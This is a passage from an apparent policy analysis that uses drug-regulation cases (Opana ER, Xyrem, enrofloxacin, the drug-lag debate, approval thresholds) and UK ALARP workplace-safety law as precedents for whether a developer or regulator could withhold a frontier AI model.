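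In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18–8 that the benefits of Endo's new Opana ER tablets no longer outweighed the risks, according to UPI (2017). On 8 June the agency asked Endo to stop selling them, the first time it had sought to remove an opioid from the market because of abuse. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *For First Time FDA Requests Removal of Opioid Medicine From Market* (2017) quotes the FDA's Commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, who promised action when an opioid's risks outweighed its benefits "not only for its intended patient population" but also because of its potential for misuse. HealthDay's *FDA asks maker of opioid painkiller opana ER to pull drug* (2017) reported that the FDA would withdraw approval if Endo refused. Endo agreed on 6 July.

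The FDA acted because people had changed how they abused the drug. A safety measure meant to deter snorting had instead led to a more dangerous form of abuse. The FDA did not claim that the tablets had stopped relieving pain or become more dangerous for patients who swallowed them as directed. So it was willing to take an effective medicine away from patients to protect other people.

The Endo case is weaker as a legal precedent. Endo gave in, so no court had to decide whether the FDA may withdraw a drug that is safe when used as the label directs.

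### The opioid framework

The FDA had already asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to regulate opioids. Their report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic*, appeared in July 2017, a week after Endo agreed to withdraw Opana ER. It recommended that the agency consider an opioid's effects on patients' households and on society, including the illegal drug trade and the spread of infectious disease. It also recommended reviewing the opioids already on sale.

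In June 2019 the FDA set out a benefit-risk framework for opioid painkillers in draft guidance. It said it would consider abuse, addiction, overdose and accidental exposure, both in patients and in other people who get hold of the drug. It would also consider how a new opioid compares with the painkillers already available. The FDA must now weigh pain relief for patients against harm to other people, but the guidance gives no formula for doing so.

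The decision also depends on what people do once the drug is gone. Consider an invented painkiller, scored in arbitrary points.

| Situation | Net benefit to patients | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug stays on sale | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| The FDA withdraws it, and everyone switches to a painkiller that is harder to abuse | +28 | −3 | +25 |
| The FDA withdraws it, patients switch to that painkiller, and people who abused the drug turn to heroin | +28 | −10 | +18 |

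The drug does more good than harm even when harm to others counts. Withdrawing it still helps overall if everyone moves to the safer painkiller, because patients lose only 2 points and other people are spared 7. If those who abused it turn to heroin, patients lose the 2 points and nobody gains. Some people who had been abusing another opioid, OxyContin, had already switched to heroin after OxyContin became harder to crush in 2010.

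A developer that withholds an AI model faces the same uncertainty, because people who would have misused it may find another model that works almost as well.

### A medicine that criminals use on other people

Most people who abuse opioids mainly endanger themselves. Sodium oxybate, a narcolepsy treatment sold as Xyrem, is a closer parallel to an AI model that helps an attacker. It is a form of GHB, a sedative that criminals have slipped into drinks to incapacitate people before assaulting them. The victims get no benefit from the drug and never agreed to take it.

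The FDA still approved Xyrem in 2002, on condition that a single central pharmacy supply it to registered patients. This gave narcolepsy patients access to the treatment while reducing the risk that it would reach criminals. Refusal would have protected few potential victims, since illegal GHB was already easy to obtain. Controlled distribution works for tablets and liquids because a pharmacy can count each dose. It would also work for an AI model that stays on its developer's servers, but not once the developer had published the model for anyone to download.

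### Enrofloxacin

The FDA took a much stricter approach to enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold as Baytril. Farmers gave it to chickens and turkeys in their drinking water to reduce deaths from bacterial infections. Enrofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, like ciprofloxacin, which doctors prescribe for people.

The FDA knew of the danger before it approved the drug. At a 1994 meeting, its advisers discussed whether bacteria in treated birds would become resistant and pass to people. They disagreed about whether to approve fluoroquinolones for poultry, but unanimously recommended restrictions and monitoring. Industry representatives told the agency that resistance was unlikely because American farms worked differently from those abroad. The FDA allowed the drug only on a vet's prescription, banned unapproved uses and set up a national system to track resistance.

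The restrictions did not work. A study published in 2002 found resistant *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, in chickens within 24 to 48 hours of treatment. FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry* reports the agency's conclusions that the drug had caused resistance in poultry, that the resistant bacteria had spread to people, and that the infections they caused were a health hazard.

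The FDA's veterinary centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2000. Bayer demanded a hearing, and the withdrawal took effect on 12 September 2005, almost five years later and twice as long as the withdrawal of Makena took. The centre had to show a reasonable basis for serious questions about the drug's safety, but did not have to prove that the drug had harmed anyone. Bayer then had to show that the drug was safe.

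### Why the benefits of enrofloxacin did not count

Bayer argued that the FDA should weigh the risk of resistant infections against the drug's benefits to animals, farmers, the environment and consumers. The agency judge who first heard the case ruled that only benefits to human health were relevant, and the Commissioner then excluded human health benefits too.

The Commissioner's reasoning starts from the two tests that American law applies to a drug for animals that people eat. The drug must be safe and effective for the animal, and the FDA may weigh benefits against risks when judging this. Food from the animal must also be safe for people, which means a "reasonable certainty of no harm". No benefit from the drug can make up for failing this second test.

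The food test comes from a 1958 law on food additives. Congress explained at the time that the test did not require proof beyond any possible doubt. The FDA had wanted to consider whether an additive was useful, but food companies objected that businesses and consumers should decide that, and Congress largely agreed. Nearly half a century later, that decision prevented Bayer from arguing that its drug was useful.

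The Commissioner also thought that weighing the benefits would be unreasonable even if the law were unclear. A doctor prescribing a medicine can compare the risk and the benefit for the same patient. Enrofloxacin treated birds, but the risk fell on people who ate chicken. The Commissioner noted that Congress had given the FDA no guidance on comparing one group's benefits with another group's costs or risks. An official deciding whether to allow a frontier model would have the same difficulty.

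Bayer argued that enrofloxacin had one benefit for the people at risk. Without the drug, it said, more birds would be sick and undersized, and processing machines would tear their intestines more often. The contaminated meat would then cause more food poisoning than the resistant bacteria did. The Commissioner examined this argument in case a court disagreed about the law, and found that it relied on a single study in which no bird had received enrofloxacin. In two of the study's five comparisons, the healthier flocks carried more *Campylobacter* than the sick ones. Bayer would therefore probably have lost even if benefits to consumers had counted.

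The ban on weighing benefits came from the Commissioner's own reading of the law. Two earlier appeal rulings had required the FDA to weigh the benefits of animal drugs, but the Commissioner concluded that later Supreme Court decisions on workplace and air pollution standards had in effect overruled them. The Animal Health Institute, a trade association that had taken part in the case, complained in its *AHI Statement Regarding Final Decision By The Commissioner On Fluoroquinolones In Poultry* (2005) that the decision would increase "animal death and suffering", but under the Commissioner's reading this was irrelevant even if true.

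The law on animal drugs also takes more account of misuse. It requires the FDA to consider whether it is reasonably certain that users will follow the label's conditions in practice. The statute's grounds for refusing a human medicine include no such requirement.

A strict rule protects outsiders only if the regulator applies it. In 1977 the FDA proposed withdrawing penicillin and tetracyclines from animal feed, but it never held hearings on the proposal. Campaigners sued and won an order requiring the agency to proceed, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that order in 2014.

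### Antibiotics that the EU reserves for people

In 1998 the EU banned farmers from adding four antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might spread to people. Pfizer, which made one of the four, virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. The EU's scientific advisers had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The court upheld the ban in 2002, holding that the authorities could act before the danger was fully proven as long as it was more than hypothetical. The EU extended the ban to all antibiotic growth promoters in 2006.

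Veterinary medicines now fall under Regulation 2019/6, which includes resistance and environmental damage in the benefit-risk balance. An authority must refuse an antibiotic for animals if the danger to public health from resistance outweighs the benefit to the animals. The FDA made no such comparison in the enrofloxacin case.

The EU reserves some antimicrobials for people, and an authority must refuse any veterinary medicine that contains one. The list, adopted in 2022, includes carbapenems, which doctors keep for infections that few other antibiotics can cure. An antimicrobial can be listed only if it is highly important for human health, resistance to it can spread from animals to people, and animals have no essential need for it. Officials consider the animals' needs when they draw up the list, so a company cannot later win authorization by showing that its product works well in pigs.

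### Pollution as a ground for refusal

Until now, EU regulators could not refuse a human medicine because of pollution. Companies have had to assess the environmental risks of new medicines, but the 2004 directive amending the rules stated that environmental impact should not be a criterion for refusal.

The final text of the new directive will change this by making an inadequate environmental risk assessment a ground for refusal, with exceptions. The European Commission's 2023 proposal required refusal if a company's assessment was incomplete or poorly substantiated, or if the company had not sufficiently addressed the risks it identified.

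Under the final compromise text from the Council of the European Union, a company's environmental assessment must state whether any ingredient is toxic and persists in the environment or builds up in living things. If the medicine contains a listed pollutant, the company must propose measures to avoid emissions to air, water and soil, or to limit them where it cannot avoid them, and explain why those measures are sufficient. For an antibiotic, it must also evaluate the risk of resistance developing at any stage from manufacture, including outside the EU, to disposal by the patient. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026) calls on EMA to cover the environmental assessment in its report on each medicine and to publish a summary.

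An authority can therefore refuse a medicine because the company did not study or address the pollution properly, without deciding how much river pollution a cancer drug's benefits would justify. The instruction to avoid emissions, or else limit them, is closer to the workplace duty to reduce risk than to a benefit-risk balance. But the text on emissions does not specify when a measure would be too expensive.

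### How far these cases support withholding a product

Medicine law allows regulators to refuse or remove a product because it harms other people, even when it works for those who use it. But this power is patchy, since the rules on animal drugs come from special legislation and Opana ER left the market with its maker's consent. In the enrofloxacin and Opana ER cases, regulators had evidence of harm from years of use. Nobody has such evidence about an AI model before its release, although the virginiamycin ruling shows that a court may accept less evidence.

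The cases also differ on whether benefits can justify harm to outsiders. Under the enrofloxacin rule, a developer would have to show with reasonable certainty that its model would not harm outsiders, however useful the model was. Hardly any general-purpose model could meet that standard, since almost any of them can help a fraudster. The opioid framework would allow a useful model to be released despite some misuse, but the decision-maker would have to choose how much harm to outsiders the users' benefit could justify. The FDA has long made that judgement for patients who both bear the risk and get the benefit, but it has much less experience of cases where the risk and the benefit fall on different people.

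## What do wrong refusals and wrong approvals cost?

A regulator decides on incomplete evidence and will sometimes be wrong. It may approve a useless or harmful product (a Type I error), or it may refuse or delay a good one (a Type II error). Either mistake can lead to deaths. With a given amount of evidence, a regulator can make fewer wrong approvals only by accepting more wrong refusals.

### Why wrong refusals are hard to see

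Suppose the regulator approves the heart failure drug and it destroys some patients' livers. Doctors report the cases, and relatives know who died and which drug they took. If the regulator refuses a drug that works, some people who would have lived die of heart failure, but nobody can identify them. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) that these victims lie in "an invisible graveyard".

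Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), an account of the American debate, quotes an FDA Commissioner who had lost count of the congressional hearings criticizing approvals but could not find one about a failure to approve a drug. Current and former European regulators have acknowledged the problem too. *The risks of risk aversion in drug regulation* (Eichler, Bloechl Daum and colleagues, 2013) warned that the harm from unsafe drugs is obvious, but the harm from not having a drug is less so.

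Other pressures favour approval. Companies and patients lobby for new drugs. Since 1992, American companies have also paid fees to the FDA under a law that set deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter, later a co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, found that the FDA approved a disproportionate number of drugs in the two months before a deadline. Those drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons as drugs approved in the months after a deadline, according to the Harvard News Office (2008).

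### The approval threshold

A regulator can use a simple rule to decide how sure it should be that a product is good before approving it. Let p be the probability that the product is good, B the gain from approving a good product, and H the loss from approving a bad one. Refusal brings neither the gain nor the loss, so the expected value of approval is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when p is greater than H/(H + B).

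If H equals B, the threshold is 0.5, so the regulator should approve any product that is more likely than not to be good. The threshold rises to 0.9 if H is 9 times B, and to 0.99 if H is 99 times B. In that last case the regulator should refuse a product with a 98% chance of being good. Out of 100 such products, the 98 good ones would bring a gain of 98B, but the two bad ones would cause a loss of 198B.

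### The option to wait

A regulator can also ask for more evidence. Suppose another trial would settle whether the product is good, but the delay would lose a fraction d of the product's benefit. The regulator would then approve only a good product, so waiting is worth p(1 − d)B. Approving at once is better only if p is greater than H/(H + dB). This is the same formula with B replaced by dB, the benefit that the delay would lose.

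| Loss if the product is bad | Approve instead of refusing if p exceeds | Approve instead of waiting if p exceeds, when delay loses a tenth of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| H = B | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| H = 9B | 0.9 | 0.989 |
| H = 99B | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Approving a product today can therefore be better than refusing it permanently but worse than waiting for the trial result. The calculation makes waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that the trial costs nothing and always gives the right answer. It also assumes that the whole loss occurs before anyone can withdraw the product. If a regulator can detect the harm early and act on it, H is smaller and immediate approval looks better.

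The harm from delay depends on the disease. Most people with advanced pancreatic cancer would die before a three-year trial ended, so for them the delay has the same effect as a refusal. Delay also raises companies' costs, which can stop them from developing some drugs. The US Congress's budget office (CBO, 2025) modelled longer review times that would push about nine months' worth of approvals into the following year. It estimated that the higher costs would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by 2%, or about one a year.

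### Peltzman and the drug lag

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of wrong refusals is Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 law that made American companies prove their drugs worked. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many drugs with new active ingredients companies would have introduced without the law. His model used the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, close to the earlier average. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was 16.

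Peltzman concluded that the 1962 law had mostly kept out drugs that patients would have valued, because they had wasted little money on useless drugs before it. He reasoned that if advertising had misled doctors, they would have abandoned the bad drugs after a few years' experience. But new drugs launched in 1960–62 had the same average share of their markets, 8.3%, one year and four years after launch.

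He estimated that reduced innovation cost $300–400 million a year and weaker price competition about $50 million more. Savings on ineffective drugs offset at most $100–150 million of this, by his estimate. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on all prescription drugs.

The weak point is the assumption that doctors learn from experience. Seidman explains that a doctor without a large controlled experiment often cannot tell whether a drug works, so a useless drug might keep its market share for years. Peltzman's own check against expert opinion also gave the law some support. The American Medical Association's reviewers doubted the effectiveness or value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman discounted the difference because it could be due to chance and because waste had not fallen as a share of the drugs' value.

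At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed stable. Peltzman's model had taken the earlier decline into account. He answered that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. When Senator Gaylord Nelson pressed him to name a valuable drug that Americans lacked, Peltzman mentioned practolol and oxprenolol, two heart drugs sold in Britain. They suited some asthma patients better than the American alternative, but further side effects emerged after their British launch.

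The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more detailed case by comparing the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, reviewing the medical evidence on them and surveying doctors in both countries. He concluded that the "drug lag", the delay in new drugs reaching Americans, had harmed them more than their regulator's caution had helped them. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drug bureau conceded that some drugs available only abroad offered potential benefits, but he rejected calls to repeal the 1962 law.

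Peltzman's article measures money wasted on ineffective drugs, so it does not settle how cautious a regulator should be about dangerous products. He leaves safety to a separate study and acknowledges that the article's method is inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. Seidman considered the safety study highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs the law had prevented.

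### A different standard for each disease

The FDA's usual statistical standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what chance would minimize the total harm from wrong approvals and wrong refusals for 25 of the deadliest diseases.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, explains the method. It measures harm on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). It sets the harm of wrongly approving a drug at 0.07 per patient, the average burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. The harm to each patient of wrongly refusing a drug is the severity of the disease, calculated from deaths and disability. The paper assumes that half of all drugs entering these trials work, and it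 adds the harm from the delay that a larger trial causes.

The table gives some of their results. The last column is H/(H + B), calculated from their costs, with 0.07 as H and the severity of the disease as B.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance for a useless drug to pass | Patients in each group | Approve if the chance that the drug works exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 28% | 1,027 | 9% |
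| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 17% | 1,300 | 13% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5% | 1,845 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 | 58% |

The FDA's 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five. The 2019 version gave similar results, with best thresholds of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. For 22 of the 25 diseases, the best trial was also larger than a conventional one, so the study does not simply support quicker approval. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients in each group to give an effective drug a 90% chance of passing.

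The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best standard would let a useless drug pass 51% of the time. The study also uses the same side-effect figure for every drug and leaves out money.

*Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) points out that a looser standard could also change which drugs companies test. Under the standard for pancreatic cancer, if half of 1,000 drugs worked, about 494 good drugs and 139 useless ones would pass. If companies responded by testing weaker candidates and only one in ten worked, about 99 good drugs and 251 useless ones would pass. On the study's figures, approving all the drugs that passed would still do more good than harm, because the study treats missing a good pancreatic cancer drug as ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

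Supporters of this approach reply that a fixed standard also implies a judgement about the harm from each kind of error, but leaves it unstated. *Toward Patient-Centered Drug Approval for Treatment of Rare Diseases* argues that the usual error rates are biased against new drugs and don't reflect how much patients lose from each mistake. In 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on statistical methods that combine trial results with earlier information. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that use these methods must do more to justify their trial designs in advance.

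### Evidence from faster approvals

The 1992 law on fees and deadlines offers a more direct test because it sped up reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that quicker access to drugs produced benefits equivalent to 180,000–310,000 years of life and harm equivalent to no more than about 56,000. This upper limit comes from attributing every later safety withdrawal to the law and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody, but it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. The result is closer in money terms. Philipson and Sun valued the gain at $18–31 billion and the loss of safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion.

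Studies disagree about whether faster reviews led to more safety problems. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 before it. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, looked only at the warnings and found no significant difference. Neither comparison can separate the effect of faster reviews from other changes over the period, such as better monitoring of side effects.

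Early approval can also help a few patients a great deal and most very little. Researchers led by Huseyin Naci of the London School of Economics estimated that early access to cancer drugs through accelerated approval gave patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, 76,000 extra years of life, as ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* reports. Three drugs for melanoma and lung cancer provided more than two-thirds of the gain, and most of the others offered little or no survival benefit. Medicare spent an average of $263,000 for each extra year. A regulator that had refused all these drugs until better evidence arrived would have lost most of the benefit by delaying those three, which it could not have identified in advance.

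The drug lag is still a concern, but regulators cause only part of it. In *Review times for new drugs and submission delays among the FDA*, Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tracked drugs through the regulatory systems of the United States, the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia. According to *Timing is everything* (2026), a summary of the study from Brown University School of Public Health, differences in availability depend more on when companies apply than on how fast regulators work.

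Some critics claim more than the evidence supports. Pearce (2026), in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, asserts that regulators cost thousands of lives by denying good drugs to dying patients for each life they save by blocking bad ones. He says Peltzman found no measurable improvement in safety, but Peltzman's 1973 article did not examine safety. He also cites an estimate that Europeans lost more than 30,000 years of life through late access to two cancer drugs, but that figure includes years lost because national health systems were slow to pay for them.

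### When the possible loss is vast and poorly known

In most of these studies, a wrong approval wastes money or harms some of the people who take the drug. People who want frontier AI models withheld often fear much larger losses. As the harm from a wrong approval (H) grows, the regulator must be closer to certain that the product is good before approving it. If a bad product would do a million times as much harm as a good one would do good, the regulator should approve only if the chance that the product is bad is below about one in a million. Testing alone could hardly justify such confidence. By the rule of three, a million uses without harm would still leave open a harm rate of three in a million.

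If the loss is also irreversible, a regulator cannot limit it by withdrawing the product later. That strengthens the case for waiting, since the regulator can end a mistaken delay by approving the product.

When H is poorly known, the regulator has to use its average over the possibilities, and the worst of them can dominate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that H is 10 times B and a 1% chance that it is 10,000 times B. The average is about 110 times B, and the unlikely case contributes 100 of that, raising the threshold from 0.91 to 0.991. If the chance of the worst case were 2%, the average would nearly double. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) quotes an older objection that the consequences of decisions about trials are too uncertain to value meaningfully. That objection is stronger for a disaster that nobody has observed.

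The formula can therefore justify refusing almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. But refusal can also forfeit vast benefits. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) found that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, for the economy as well as for health. If B equals H, the threshold falls back to 0.5, however large both are.

Waiting helps only if somebody is collecting evidence that could change the decision. If no feasible study would narrow the estimate of H, a regulator that delays gives up part of the benefit and learns nothing. It may do better to limit the loss itself, for instance by allowing only a small, reversible release.

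## Can a workplace duty to reduce risk require giving up an activity?

The ALARP duty in UK workplace safety law mostly applies to activities already under way, such as running a mine or a chemical plant. Stopping the activity would eliminate the risk, so the duty's value as a precedent for withholding an AI model depends partly on whether it can require an employer to stop.

### The duty to employees and to the public

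Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of their employees. Section 3 requires them to avoid exposing other people to risk. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable" and bind every employer in Great Britain, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

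Section 3 extends a chemical company's duty to protect people beyond those who work in its plant to the families who live beside it. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. In a case about the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger.

Guidance for inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety, limits the duty to harms that a company can reasonably foresee and can either control or mitigate. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes its own decisions, gives the example of a railway operator that raises its fares. The operator does not have to work out whether passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous, because it cannot control how people choose to travel. HSE leaves that question to the government. An agency that withdraws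 an opioid, by contrast, has to consider whether patients will switch to something more dangerous.

### The test in Edwards

The Court of Appeal set the test for "reasonably practicable" in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), 25 years before the Act. The case concerned whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. As HSE quotes the judgment, Lord Justice Asquith described a calculation in which the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight the cost should carry.

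HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, explains that inspectors presume a company should adopt a measure unless the company can prove otherwise. Under this test, a company would have to adopt a measure that cost slightly more than it was worth, which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is clearly not.

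A duty-holder has to show only that further safety measures would cost far too much. Unlike a drug's maker, it does not have to justify the activity itself. The duty is the same whether a factory makes garden ornaments or insulin.

Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has accepted as satisfying the law, rather than doing the calculation themselves. A precaution does not automatically qualify as good practice because everyone in an industry uses it, or because a few unusually careful firms do. A new technology may have no accepted good practice, in which case the company has to compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles.

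### What counts as a sacrifice

The sacrifice is what the measure costs the duty-holder. HSE includes the price of installing, running and maintaining it, and any output lost as a direct result, for instance because a new guard slows a machine down. HSE also counts the loss from stopping production to fit the guard, though it expects the duty-holder to use planned maintenance periods where possible. The duty-holder must subtract any savings from the measure.

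Whether the company can afford the measure is irrelevant, as is the project's financial viability. HSE wants firms to compete on equal terms, so a struggling firm has to meet the same standard as a rich one. ONR applies the same rule to nuclear sites.

Customers' losses are not part of the duty-holder's sacrifice either. If a company stopped making a chemical, the calculation would include its own lost income but not its customers' trouble in finding a substitute.

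### When a disproportion is gross

No court has set a figure for gross disproportion, and HSE has no formula for calculating one. HSE believes that when the risk is greater, the ratio of cost to benefit may be higher before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate.

HSE's specialists in major hazards have been more definite. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* told inspectors that when a risk was already very low, a company still had to adopt any measure that cost no more than its safety benefit, and possibly one that cost twice as much. For a risk close to the unacceptable level, the cost limit was at least 10 times the benefit. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered sites that store large quantities of dangerous chemicals, mentioned 10 as a suggested upper value for this multiple. HSE has since withdrawn both documents, so the factor of 10 in the following example is only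 an illustration.

To calculate the ratio, HSE needs a money value for preventing a death. In 2001 it used about £1 million, taken from the assessment of new roads. By 2008 the value had risen to about £1.65 million. It is a value for small reductions in risk spread over many people, and HSE does not present it as the worth of anyone's life.

### Closing a £50 million plant

Suppose that leaks from a chemical plant are expected to kill 0.4 people over the plant's life, or four for every ten such plants. At the 2001 value of £1 million per death, preventing them is worth £400,000. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must pay up to £4 million to prevent them. The plant is worth £50 million to the company.

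| Option | Cost | Deaths averted | Value of the deaths averted | Cost divided by value | Within the factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic shut-off valves | £2 million | 0.3 | £300,000 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Full containment | £3 million | 0.4 | £400,000 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Closing the plant | £50 million | 0.4 | £400,000 | 125 | No |

The company has to build the containment, even though the valves are cheaper and save slightly more lives per pound. HSE expects duty-holders to choose the option that leaves the least risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. Closing the plant would save no more lives than the containment and would cost 125 times the value assigned to those lives in the calculation.

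If full containment were impossible, the company would install the valves, leaving 0.1 expected deaths. Closing the plant would then cost 500 times the value of preventing those deaths. Each safety measure the company adopts therefore weakens the case for closure.

The duty can still lead to closure in two situations. First, if the plant could be expected to kill six people and no cheaper measure would help, the company would have to spend up to £60 million to prevent those deaths, which is more than the plant is worth. Second, the plant might be worth very little. An owner who expected to earn only £2 million more from it could not refuse the £3 million containment because it would put the plant out of business. The owner would have to pay or close, so the duty can end a marginal activity without anyone ordering it to stop.

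All this assumes that closure counts as a safety measure. HSE's account of the sacrifice involved in reducing a risk mentions temporary shutdowns but not permanent ones.

### When the danger is part of the business

HSE comes closest to answering this in a passage about choosing between designs. A company planning a hazardous site may have to submit a safety case, which describes the dangers and how the company will control them. If the design does not reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, HSE may reject the safety case, ask the company to consider another design or prevent further work.

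HSE describes an exception for cases where a company could not achieve "the very essence or ethos of the business" without the design. It says that, depending on the legal context and the circumstances, HSE could not then stop the undertaking by rejecting the design. The company would only have to reduce the design's risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE calls such cases rare, because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. So it can usually insist on a safer way without ending the business. If a company can make the same product by a safer process at a reasonable cost, it has to switch. If only the dangerous process can make the product, HSE may have to accept that process.

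The rules on hazardous substances follow the same pattern. An employer must first try to avoid using the substance or replace it with a safer one. If neither is reasonably practicable, the employer may rely on controls such as ventilation, and on protective equipment for workers only as a last resort. A furniture maker might therefore have to give up a toxic varnish but could go on making furniture.

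In two other documents, HSE also assumes that the activity will continue. In its guidance for chemical sites, it tells companies to list every further measure that could reduce the risk, and remarks that most will find something they can do "without shutting the plant down completely", which implies that closure is not one of the measures to list. HSE also tells new staff that some accidents will happen even where companies have complied with the law, because only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely.

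HSE cites no judgment to support the "essence or ethos" passage, and the courts ultimately decide what the Act requires. The exception also depends on how broadly a company may describe its business. A firm might say that it makes pesticides or that it makes one particular pesticide, and an AI developer could similarly say that it makes AI models or one particular model. Under the broader description, the company could give up the product and still have its business, so the exception would not protect the product.

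### Risks that HSE will not tolerate

HSE's policy documents go further than its account of the duty. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk people should have to tolerate. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, later revised) stated that some risks are so great, or their outcomes so unacceptable, that they "must be refused altogether". In 2001 *Reducing risks, protecting people* extended the approach to other industries and divided risks into three regions.

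| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The company reduces the risk or the activity ends, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
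| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though the legal duty still applies |

These limits are guidelines, and they protect individuals in a way the cost calculation does not. If the chemical plant operates for 40 years, the expected 0.4 deaths average 0.01 a year. If 100 workers share this risk equally, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is tolerable if the company has done what is reasonably practicable. If five workers bear the whole risk, each faces 1 in 500, which is twice the limit. The expected number of deaths, and therefore the value of preventing them, is the same in both cases.

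For major industrial sites, HSE also proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 4,000 of an explosion that would kill 60 people would breach this limit. Yet over 40 years the expected number of deaths is 0.6, so with a factor of 10 the company would not have to spend more than £6 million on preventing them.

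HSE admits that its limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate in construction, one of the more dangerous industries, was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers.

Bans are rare too. HSE considers one when no control measure would reliably work, or when the public will not accept the risk even though experts think the controls are adequate. The first reason led to bans on 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical that is very hard to contain, and on certain lead glazes in pottery. The second helps explain why people under 18 may not do certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture. None of these bans closed an industry, because potters had safer glazes, manufacturers had alternatives to 2-naphthylamine, and adults could still do the lead work.

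### The company's duty and the regulator's policy

*Reducing risks, protecting people* also says that HSE must consider a ban where an activity's benefits cannot justify its risks, a test that resembles a medicine regulator's benefit-risk balance. However, the document describes how HSE makes its own decisions, including what new law to propose, and its preface says that it is not guidance on what duty-holders need to do. It would not legally oblige a company to stop if the company concluded that its product was not worth the danger.

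HSE may also take more into account than a duty-holder must. When it considers a ban, it can count the choice and convenience consumers would lose. It recognizes that people tolerate risks in return for jobs, cheaper goods and electricity. The Edwards test leaves out most of these benefits.

The burden of acting also differs. Unlike the sale of a new medicine, most hazardous activities are lawful until somebody makes the case for a ban, which then requires new regulations. Exceptions include nuclear power stations, whose operators need a licence, and some other sites, whose operators must submit safety cases. HSE generally treats licensing as a last resort because it takes so many resources.

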